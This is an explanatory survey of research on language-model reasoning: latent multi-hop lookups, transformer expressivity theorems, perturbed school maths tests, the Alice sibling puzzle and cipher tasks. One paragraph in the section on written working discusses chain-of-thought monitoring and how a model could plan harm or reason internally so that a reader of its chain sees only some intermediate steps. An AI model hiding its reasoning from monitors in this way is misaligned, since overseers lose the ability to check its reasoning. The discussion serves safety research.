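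Latent reasoning also improves with targeted training. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that supervising a model's internal states gives two-hop accuracy similar to that of a written chain of thought, with less computation.

### Looking for the bridge inside the network

If a model takes two hops, the bridge entity should appear in its internal values before the answer does. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, searched for it in Llama 2 with 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They converted each layer's values at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" into probabilities for the next word, then checked the probability of the first token of his name. It was higher than when the prompt named a different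 song, such as "Thriller", in about 70% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

For the second hop, the team artificially strengthened the model's recall of Stevie Wonder and checked whether its predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did in 60% of cases. The first-hop and second-hop effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance. But the first effect occurred in 70% of cases and the second in 60%, so they would coincide in about 42% of cases even if they were unrelated. The rates also varied widely between question types. For up to 23% of types, both effects occurred in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

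Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied at which layer each hop happens. They tested six models on queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", after removing those that a model could answer from "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". To find out what a set of internal values represented, they copied it into a second prompt of names followed by short descriptions and let the model continue. If the model then described John Lennon, the copied values represented him.

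The bridge, here John Lennon, usually became readable in the early layers, at the word "Imagine". The answer, Yoko Ono, appeared later, at the last word of the query. This suggests how a model might know both facts and still fail. A network runs its layers once, in order. If it identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse, even though earlier layers do.

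To test this, the researchers took the values from a later layer, put them back into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the network continue. This "back-patching" lets the model use its early layers a second time. It repaired 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. However, the team counted an answer as repaired if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations, so some repairs may be luck. The evidence for lateness is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the final answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. Three of the other models showed a smaller delay, and the remaining two showed none.

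Lateness can't explain everything Balesni and colleagues saw either. They point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would happen to be in the right order, so accuracy should be near 50% instead of at chance. They also trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24 to guarantee the right order, and the model still failed. When they rewarded the model for representing the bridge at layer 10, it learned to do this for the training examples but not for new ones.

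*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that models work through the hops in order. The paper applies the same reading technique to questions of two to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 had answered correctly. At the last word of four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at around layer 4 on average, and the first bridge only at around layer 19. If the model resolved one hop after another across its layers, the bridge would become readable before the answer. The technique is approximate and may miss a bridge that is present in some other form, but an answer that appears so early could also come from a direct association rather than a chain of lookups.

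### The Dallas graph

Lindsey and colleagues use the Dallas question as the introductory example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where they draw an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". A second path leads from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, so the model uses both the two-hop route and a shortcut.

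The team then tested the first path by changing the intermediate state. They replaced the Texas features with California features recorded on a question about Oakland. The prompt still contained "Dallas", but the model answered "Sacramento". A remembered link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so later parts of the network must use the intermediate state. But the test covered only one well-known city in one model, so it doesn't show how often models answer this way.

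### What the theorems say

Theorems about transformers often come up as an explanation for two-hop failures. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists the mothers of *n* people, then the professions of *n* people, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. They prove that a single transformer layer cannot answer such questions reliably if

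*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log₂ *n*,

where *H* is the number of attention heads, *d* is how many numbers each head outputs and *p* is the number of bits in each.

The proof imagines dividing the prompt among three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to answer. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen matters, so she has to send all the professions, which takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. An attention layer has the same problem. Each head takes one weighted average over the whole prompt, and the list of professions contributes only *d* + 1 numbers to it. If those numbers can't hold the list, two different lists will produce the same numbers, and the layer will get some questions wrong.

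For a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, roughly the dimensions of a layer in GPT-3, the theorem starts to apply at about 14,400 people. Even then, the error rate it guarantees never exceeds a third. More importantly, the proof covers only one layer, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it breaks down for several, since a second layer can use what the first retrieved. They also remark that the same argument applies to a list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token, yet deployed models answer such questions easily.

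Peng and colleagues separately showed that a transformer with any fixed number of layers that answers at once cannot solve problems such as derivability for all sizes, if a widely believed conjecture about computer memory (L ≠ NL) is true. Derivability is the problem of deciding whether a list of permitted steps can lead from a starting point to a goal, with no limit on the number of hops. According to Quanta Magazine, Peng and others proved in December 2024, without relying on such conjectures, that multi-layer transformers cannot solve some compositional tasks. Peng says that a larger model can solve harder problems, but that the problems can always grow too.

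Written steps change the result, and their number matters. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*:

| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at most; still not derivability |
| About *n* | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can, such as tracking five cups |
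| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

The limits in the table assume that the network's numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the text, and several also depend on standard conjectures. The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer, with simplified attention and a modified normalisation step.

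These theorems concern what happens as the number of hops, or the size of the lists, grows without limit, so none of them explains why GPT-4o failed to answer where Russ's spouse was born. Two lookups fit easily into a network with dozens of layers, and Llama 3 8B completed both when one of the facts was natural. The failure on two hops must therefore come from how the model learned the facts in training.

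### Work that has to appear in the text

The theorems are more useful for interpreting a chain of thought. If a task needs more sequential steps than one forward pass can provide, and a model solves it reliably, then the model must do some of the computation in the text. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by defining a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. If someone replaces the chain a model has written with filler or a copy of the question, only a fixed number of passes remains. These amount to a circuit of fixed depth, so the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

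They tested the prediction on a variant of the five-cup problem in which each move is one of 60 rearrangements. Small transformers that wrote down the running result solved sequences of every length from 8 to 128 moves, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the written results. Transformers trained to answer immediately solved only short sequences, although those with more layers could solve longer ones.

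When He and colleagues erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models, accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain. These results are harder to interpret because nobody knows the ceiling for such problems. A finished chain also usually states the answer, so erasing it removes the answer as well as the reasoning. When the team kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer.

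This gives some support to monitoring AI systems by reading their chains of thought, but the theorem doesn't require the text to be readable, or to be an accurate account of the model's reasons, which experiments on faithfulness examine separately. It also doesn't protect against short computations. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model planning something harmful may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, where models combine facts most easily. *Physics of Language Models* notes that a model that takes two hops internally for each step it writes could reason twice as deeply with a chain of the same length. Someone reading that chain would find only every second intermediate result.

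## School maths problems with altered wording

A school word problem states all the facts the solver needs, so missing knowledge can't explain a wrong answer. GSM8K, a 2021 collection of over 8,000 such problems, became a standard test for language models, and by 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test questions. Because the questions were public, some might have appeared in the models' training data and raised their scores. Researchers therefore began altering the wording to see whether scores fell.

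### Apple's templates

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of the test questions into templates with variables for the names and numbers. They added conditions to keep each problem sensible, for example by making the answer a whole number. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each. They then gave the tests to 25 models, with eight solved examples in the prompt, and let the models write out their reasoning before answering.

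Each model's score varied from test to test. Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best test than on its worst. By the team's count, 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the variants. Changing the numbers in a question lowered scores more than changing the names did.

The team also added and removed clauses. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call:

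| Version | Pricing rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One clause fewer | Every minute costs $0.60 | $36 |
| Standard | After 10 minutes, the price falls to $0.50 | $31 |
| One clause more | After 25 minutes, it falls again to $0.30 | $24 |
| Two clauses more | Bills over $10 also get a 25% discount | $18 |

Accuracy fell most on a further set, GSM-NoOp, which adds a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The altered version mentions that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Llama3-8B and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini both subtracted the five and answered 185.

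| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses more | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruct) | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8B (instruct) | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

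Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that language models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce steps from their training data. As further evidence, they describe a test in which the prompt gave eight solved versions of the same question, without the remark, before the version with it. This should have made the right method obvious, but most of the models they report results for did no better. A few weaker models improved a lot, which they note but don't explain.

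The table's strongest support for the hypothesis comes from the irrelevant remarks, which lowered every model's score. New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o or o1-mini, even in 2024. Extra clauses make a problem harder for anyone, so lower scores are expected there, and o1-preview handled them well.

### Chance and larger numbers

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova and two colleagues reanalysed the published scores, starting with the variation between tests. If a model has probability *p* of solving each of *n* questions, the number it solves has variance *np*(1 − *p*). With 100 questions and *p* = 0.8, the variance is 16 and the standard deviation is 4, so scores from 72 to 88 are unremarkable. The variation Apple observed was smaller than this formula predicts. The formula also explains why scores spread out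 as the problems got harder, because the variance is greatest when *p* is one half. Mirzadeh and colleagues had taken this spread as a sign of pattern matching.

Chance also affects the comparison with the original questions, because there are only 100 of them. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, three of the 25 did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Across all the models together, they found weak evidence of a decline. With so few originals, though, the comparison would usually miss a real drop of five points.

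Some of the decline may come from harder arithmetic. The Apple paper prints only one template in full. The original question has 62 toys, but the template draws a number between 100 and 500, so it can't reproduce the original. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is not far from the model's total drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template.

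In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who has understood a problem will solve it every time, whatever the names, so each answer shouldn't be treated as a weighted coin toss. They show that Gemma2-9B failed some renamed versions of questions it had originally solved. This is good evidence of inconsistency, since renaming doesn't change the arithmetic. It doesn't show whether the model lacks a general method or has one and applies it unreliably.

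Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and kept track of which variant came from which question. For each model they fitted an equation of this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = *a*ₜ + *b* × (1 for a variant, 0 for an original) + *c* × *γ*

Here *a*ₜ is how easy template *t* is, and *γ* is the sum of the numbers' base-10 logarithms, a measure of their size. The coefficient *b* is the effect of altering the question, after allowing for larger numbers. Larger numbers matter because they have more digits and appear less often in training data.

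Altering the question had a significant effect on eight of the 20 models when the analysis left out the *γ* term. Adding the term made the effect non-significant for four of those eight. The team also confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, a difference that Apple's paper had played down.

The remaining drops seem to have different causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short Python program for a computer to run, which suggests weak arithmetic. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the solved examples began by listing the given quantities, so it may have struggled to track what each number referred to. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than learned patterns. These diagnoses are based only on the models' answers, and every model had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

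### Are the irrelevant remarks irrelevant?

The statistical objections don't apply to GSM-NoOp, where Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop for every model. The main objection here is that people usually mention things for a reason, so a pupil who reads that five kiwis were small might suspect that the teacher wants those five left out.

Apple did not release the GSM-NoOp questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) had to build a substitute. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote remarks for 945 usable questions, and GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark was irrelevant. Only 117 passed. One of these mentions a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, but the customer is buying fewer. A rejected remark says that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the points total.

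With the unfiltered remarks, accuracy fell about as much as in Apple's tests. With the filtered ones, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two points, too little to distinguish from no loss. The GPT-4o version dates from 2024, so two years of progress can't explain the smaller drop. Much of the original drop probably came from remarks that a reasonable reader might have used to solve the problem.

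The filter may remove remarks that confuse models along with those that are ambiguous to people, because remarks that GPT-5.5 can easily dismiss are probably easy for other strong models to dismiss too. When Claude Opus was the judge, its judgments differed from GPT-5.5's on many remarks, although the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Human judges would be a better check. At least one of Apple's examples is also unambiguous. It lists what school supplies cost now, asks what Liam should pay now, and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

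*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates the effect of a remark's meaning from the effects of its length and numbers. For each new remark in the style of GSM-NoOp, the researchers wrote a filler clause with the same number but no reason to calculate with it. When the models could write out their steps, the filler lowered accuracy by about 5 points and the remark lowered it by about twice as much. Filler without any digits had no detectable effect. A stray number therefore lowers accuracy by itself, and a context that suggests using it in a calculation lowers accuracy further.

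Models in 2025 still struggled with harder tests of distraction. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) added one to fifteen irrelevant statements to each problem. On problems that took five steps, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the steps fell from 26% with one irrelevant statement to 2% with fifteen, and Grok-3-Beta's fell from 43% to 19%. In *DAGGER* (2026), which uses problems in Bengali, irrelevant statements lowered reasoning models' scores by 14 to 20 points. The best of them, Qwen 3-8B, did much better than ordinary models, but reasoning models used about five times as many tokens. Changing only the numbers in a problem also still lowers scores in some languages. Kosei Uemura's page at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, describes MGSM-Pro, a test in nine languages that found large drops in many of those with little training text.

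### How irrelevant text affects the computation

Researchers have started to trace distraction inside the network, though mostly not on maths problems. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) examines questions that follow irrelevant text and finds that some attention heads copy words from that text into the computation of the answer. To check this, the researchers replaced what the heads read at one irrelevant position while keeping the heads' attention to that position fixed. The heads' output shifted towards the new word. If heads do the same in word problems, information about the five small kiwis would reach the later layers along with the numbers needed for the answer.

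*Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) examines the attention heads that draw most on the relevant part of a prompt. When the researchers made these heads attend to that part more strongly, the models became less distractible. This suggests that models can sometimes pick out the relevant information but give it too little weight.

Someone who reads only a model's chain of thought may not be able to tell that irrelevant text has affected it. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that such text made reasoning models write shorter chains of thought for the same competition problems. Qwen3-32B typically wrote that the extra text was irrelevant and continued with the problem, and the researchers saw no sign of confusion.

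### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

GSM-Symbolic covers 100 problems, but its effects on strong models are small or open to dispute. Researchers at the German non-profit LAION and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre instead tested one very simple problem many times. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The first version of the paper, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), reported a "complete reasoning breakdown" in its subtitle. The journal version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), makes the milder claim that models generalise poorly.

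The study used four versions of the problem and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o got 59% right, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models of the time stayed below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer. The usual mistake was to answer with the number of sisters Alice has, which leaves out Alice herself. Since the wrong answer was often the most common one, a majority vote over many attempts would not have helped.

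The team then kept the opening sentence and changed the question. Models did well when asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Counting the girls requires the same sum as the original question, *M* + 1, so the models could count Alice as a girl and add one. They failed only when they had to take her brother's point of view.

Chance can't explain why GPT-4 solved one version almost always and another almost never over dozens of runs. But the evidence is narrow, as Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge when they call for more varied problems. The four versions also differ in more than their numbers, because two mention the sisters first and two mention the brothers first. The results show that GPT-4 was unreliable on this problem, but not which detail caused its errors or how many other problems would have the same effect.

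Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the problem became public and solved nearly every version. But it failed a similar problem that the team had not yet published, in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. (The answer is seven, because Bob is also her brother.) The team suspected contamination. To test whether it could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. The model went from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct, but still failed the version with Bob. Contamination is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for Claude's result.

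Reasoning models did better, but their results were still uneven. To reduce the risk of contamination, the team tested them on a version about friends instead of siblings. Everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends, and the question is how many female friends Alice's male friend has. The table compares the models' scores on this version with their scores on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition-style problems.

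| Model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The scores of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less, and averaged above 70% on the problem about Alice's brother and two harder versions. The study included no models from 2026, so it doesn't show whether today's models still get the problem wrong.

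### Comparison with people

Critics often appeal to what a person would do. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the scores of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only the names change, but they did not measure this. People also make mistakes when they copy numbers or carry digits.

*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) tested both people and language models. Unlike the usual perturbation test, it kept most of the wording and changed the mathematics. One original problem is about people who work together, so the amount they produce depends on how many there are. In the altered version they walk together, and the distance is the same for any number of walkers. People found the altered problems easier, while the models' accuracy fell significantly. In 52.8% of the wrong answers, the models had used the method for the original problem.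 This is better evidence of pattern matching than a lower score alone, because the errors show which pattern the models followed. The finding applies to models from 2024, such as GLM-4.

### Better tests and more varied training

A score on a fixed list of questions doesn't show how much a model's answers depend on the wording, so it helps to report results over many variants. But variants can't replace new problems, because 5,000 versions of 100 questions still sample only 100 kinds of question. An error estimate that treats the versions as independent will be too small. Długosz and colleagues and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* avoid this error by resampling whole templates instead of single questions.

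New test sets help with contamination. GSM1K, for example, imitates the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Its makers have kept it private, which stops the questions from entering training data but also prevents other researchers from checking them. Public templates can generate endless new questions, but developers can train on those too, as the fine-tuned Llama model illustrates.

As a remedy, training models on variants of a few problem templates seems to teach them little beyond those templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added clause. The model got slightly better at new problems of that kind but worse at problems with two added clauses. Song and colleagues, who count distraction by irrelevant text among models' cognitive biases, report that such biases often return when the context changes.

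Broader training in reasoning looks more promising. The developers of s1.1-32B fine-tuned an ordinary model on only about 1,000 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, none of them related to Alice, and the resulting model came top of the table above. However, R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, which is the same size and also learned from a DeepSeek model's written reasoning, almost never solved the friends problem.

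## Ciphers and other tasks with unlikely answers

GPT-4 solved some versions of the problem about Alice's brother and failed others that were no harder, and the results didn't show why. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict such differences. They borrowed a method from biology and cognitive science that explains a creature's abilities by the problems it had to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, store thousands of seeds a year and do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds.

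Language models are trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text, a task called autoregression. McCoy and colleagues expected this training to affect performance even on tasks where probability should not matter. They predicted that models would do better when the task is common, when the correct answer is likely text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is likely text.

### Decoding a message by hand

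A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. Counting back three places from each letter decodes it, turning F into C, D into A and W into T. The same procedure works for every shift and every message, so a person who can decode one shift cipher should be able to decode the others.

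But some shifts are much more common online than others. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the natural choice for a first example. McCoy and colleagues encoded 100 ordinary sentences with each of the 25 possible shifts. They told GPT-4 which shift they had used, showed it one example and asked for the decoded sentence, without asking for intermediate steps.

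| Shift | CAT becomes | GPT-4's accuracy on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DBU | 82% |
| 2 | ECV | 2% |
| 3 | FDW | 76% |
| 13 | PNG | 51% |
| Any other | | under 3% |

Difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 failed with a shift of 2 but succeeded with shifts of 1 and 3. Frequency explains this well, but it doesn't explain the order of the three successes (1, 3 and 13), since 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text that the team sampled. The team suggests that GPT-4's training data had a different mix of documents from that sample.

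The team then kept the shift at 13 and changed the messages. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on ordinary sentences to 13% on jumbled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Bayes' rule suggests why:

*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

The first factor on the right depends on the cipher, and the second is how likely the answer is as a piece of text. For someone who applies the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. For a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly, the first factor is above zero for some wrong answers, so the second can determine which answer the model gives.

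One test sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose that a model's imperfect decoding of the cipher favours "owl" over "own" by 50 to 1, but that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" in that sentence. Multiplying these odds favours "own" by 20 to 1, and GPT-4 answered "own". Across a set of sentences that each contained one odd word, it replaced that word with the expected one more often than it decoded the word correctly. With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it sometimes produced famous lines unrelated to the message, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The formula predicts such answers when the first factor, the evidence from the cipher, carries almost no information.

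GPT-4 showed similar gaps on other tasks:

| Task | Likely case | Unlikely case |
|---|---|---|
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
| Spell a word from a list of words | Using their first letters: 76% | Using their second letters: 3% |
| Multiply a number, then add | By 9/5, plus 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit): 33% | By 7/5, plus 31: 0% |
| Reverse the order of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence: 97% | Answer is a jumble: 53% |
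| Encode with a shift of 13 | Input is an ordinary sentence: 21% | Input is a jumble: 11% |

Some of the unlikely cases may simply be harder. Sorting is a useful check because web text mentions ascending and descending order for numbers about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82% and 80%), so working backwards is not hard in itself.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for language models than others, not that the harder ones are impossible. They also point out that a preference for likely text can help, as when a model corrects a typing error. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives a more striking example. Language models can often recover the meaning of a sentence after someone has replaced most of its content words with nonsense, turning "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He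 dragged a spare chair". The preference for likely text helps in this case because the answer is an ordinary sentence, even though the input is extremely unlikely.

### What changes when the model writes out the steps

The cipher scores above are for answers given without intermediate steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had models decode seven-letter words one letter at a time, writing down each result. GPT-4, which had scored near zero on most shifts, then averaged 32%. When they replaced the letters with numbers, so that decoding became arithmetic, GPT-4 was almost perfect. It could therefore do the calculation but didn't apply it reliably to letters.

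To find out how the model was solving the ciphers, the researchers predicted the pattern of scores that each possible method would produce. A solver that followed the rule exactly would get everything right. One that had only memorised ciphers would do best on common shifts, and one that guessed likely words would do best when the answer was a common word. A solver that followed the rule but sometimes made mistakes would do worse the more places it had to count.

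Because the alphabet wraps around, moving back 25 places leads to the same letter as moving forward one, so a shift of *n* needs only min(*n*, 26 − *n*) moves. If each move had a 1% chance of error, a solver would correctly decode 93% of seven-letter words at a shift of 1 or 25, but only 40% at a shift of 13.

GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew towards 12 and recovered at the largest shifts. Its errors also suggest that it moved both ways through the alphabet. With a shift of 20, for instance, the short way to decode a letter is to go forward 6 places, but GPT-4 often gave the letter 6 places back.

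Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, where it would have been lowest if slips were the only source of error. This is the best evidence of memorisation, because 13 is the only very common shift that isn't also small.

The probability of the answer had just as clear an effect. Prabhakar and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure how probable each word was and sorted the words into five groups. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable group, which contained words like "shrines", and 26% of the least probable group, which contained strings like "xcbrouw".

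To separate the three influences, the researchers fitted an equation of this form to the results:

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b*₁ × log *P*(answer) + *b*₂ × (how common the shift is) + *b*₃ × min(*n*, 26 − *n*) + controls

The controls were the probability of the encoded word and the shift *n* itself. All three factors were highly significant, and Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends. Each factor predicts success when the others are held fixed, but this does not show that the network has a separate mechanism for each.

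The letters a model writes don't always match its final word. It may write S, T, A, Z and then answer "STAY". The table shows how often this happened, out of 100 words in each row.

| Shift and type of answer | Letters and answer both right | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, common words | 19 | 34 | 7 | 40 |
| 4, nonsense | 7 | 1 | 14 | 78 |
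| 13, common words | 15 | 55 | 1 | 29 |
| 13, nonsense | 7 | 19 | 9 | 65 |

With common words, GPT-4 reached most of its correct answers after writing at least one wrong letter in its working. Its tendency to produce likely words seems to have corrected these errors, but with nonsense the same tendency often led to a wrong answer despite correct working. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 also recovered from wrong letters in 19 of the nonsense cases, compared with one at a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it had a second, memorised route from the coded text to the answer. It had probably memorised how letters or fragments change rather than whole words, since it's unlikely to have seen "xcbrouw" in code.

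Even so, GPT-4's accuracy depended on writing out the letters. When the researchers told it to work through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter, its accuracy fell back to about the same level as when it answered immediately.

### A model trained to reason

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the 2023 tests on o1-preview, the first public version of OpenAI's o1. O1-preview did much better than earlier models, particularly on rare versions of tasks. It was 99.9% accurate at forming a word from the second letters of a list of words, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

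The probability of the answer still made a large difference. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. At first, the model seemed to do equally well on common and rare tasks, but its scores were so high that they could have hidden a difference. The team therefore made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", and the model then did much better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It also did better with a shift of 13 than a shift of 12, but only when the messages were unlikely.

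OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported its length, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty. The model typically used more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more tokens to spell a word from the second letters of other words than from their first letters, although it got nearly all of both right. Reasoning training had let the model overcome the difficulty, but doing so took extra work.

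McCoy and colleagues propose two explanations. The model may still favour likely text as it writes each step, or it may favour chains of thought that lead to likely answers. They suggest letting the model run Python code as a possible remedy. A few lines of code can decode any shift cipher, however improbable the message. The model still has to write the right program, which is easy for ciphers but not for every task. The o1 results date from 2024 and are a poor guide to the size of these effects in the reasoning models of 2026.

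### Addition in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar idea with counterfactual tasks, which keep the method of a familiar task but change one of its usual assumptions. One is addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so "10" means nine. To add 37 and 45, we start with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one nine and three left over. We write 3 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 83, whereas in base 10 it would be 82.

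A model might fail because it ignored the instruction about the base. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked for the number after a given one, which requires much less calculation. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20. GPT-4 usually passed these checks across the 11 tasks in the study. Other tasks included chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

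All four models in the study, including GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, did consistently worse on the counterfactual versions, whether or not they were asked to think step by step. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap, but it remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

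Wu and colleagues found that the models beat random guessing on most of the tasks even under the changed rules, and that models that did better under the normal rules usually did better under the changed ones too. This suggests that some of the models' skill carried over, so the team doesn't conclude that they were merely reciting. GPT-4's accuracy also fell more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as the numbers got longer. The team attributes this to memorisation, but a lower error rate at each step in base 10 would produce the same pattern.

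An obvious objection is that people would do worse in base 9 too. Most adults know by heart that 7 + 5 = 12, but would have to work out that the sum is written as 13 in base 9. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse under time pressure, but hypothesize that the difference would shrink or vanish if people had time to think and check. They did not test this on people. People's steady scores on Lewis and Mitchell's scrambled-alphabet puzzles give the hypothesis some support, but that was a different task. GPT-4's lower scores in base 9 are good evidence that its skill depended on familiar conditions, but without human scores for comparison, they are weak evidence that people differ from it in kind.

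### Symbols inside the network

The cipher and base-9 results both suggest a mixture of rule-following and learned statistics. Cognitive scientists have long argued about whether minds need symbols, which are separate units that rules can combine in new ways. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) count the way people combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly among the strongest evidence that human minds use symbols. A neural network uses lists of numbers, called vectors, and has no built-in symbols.

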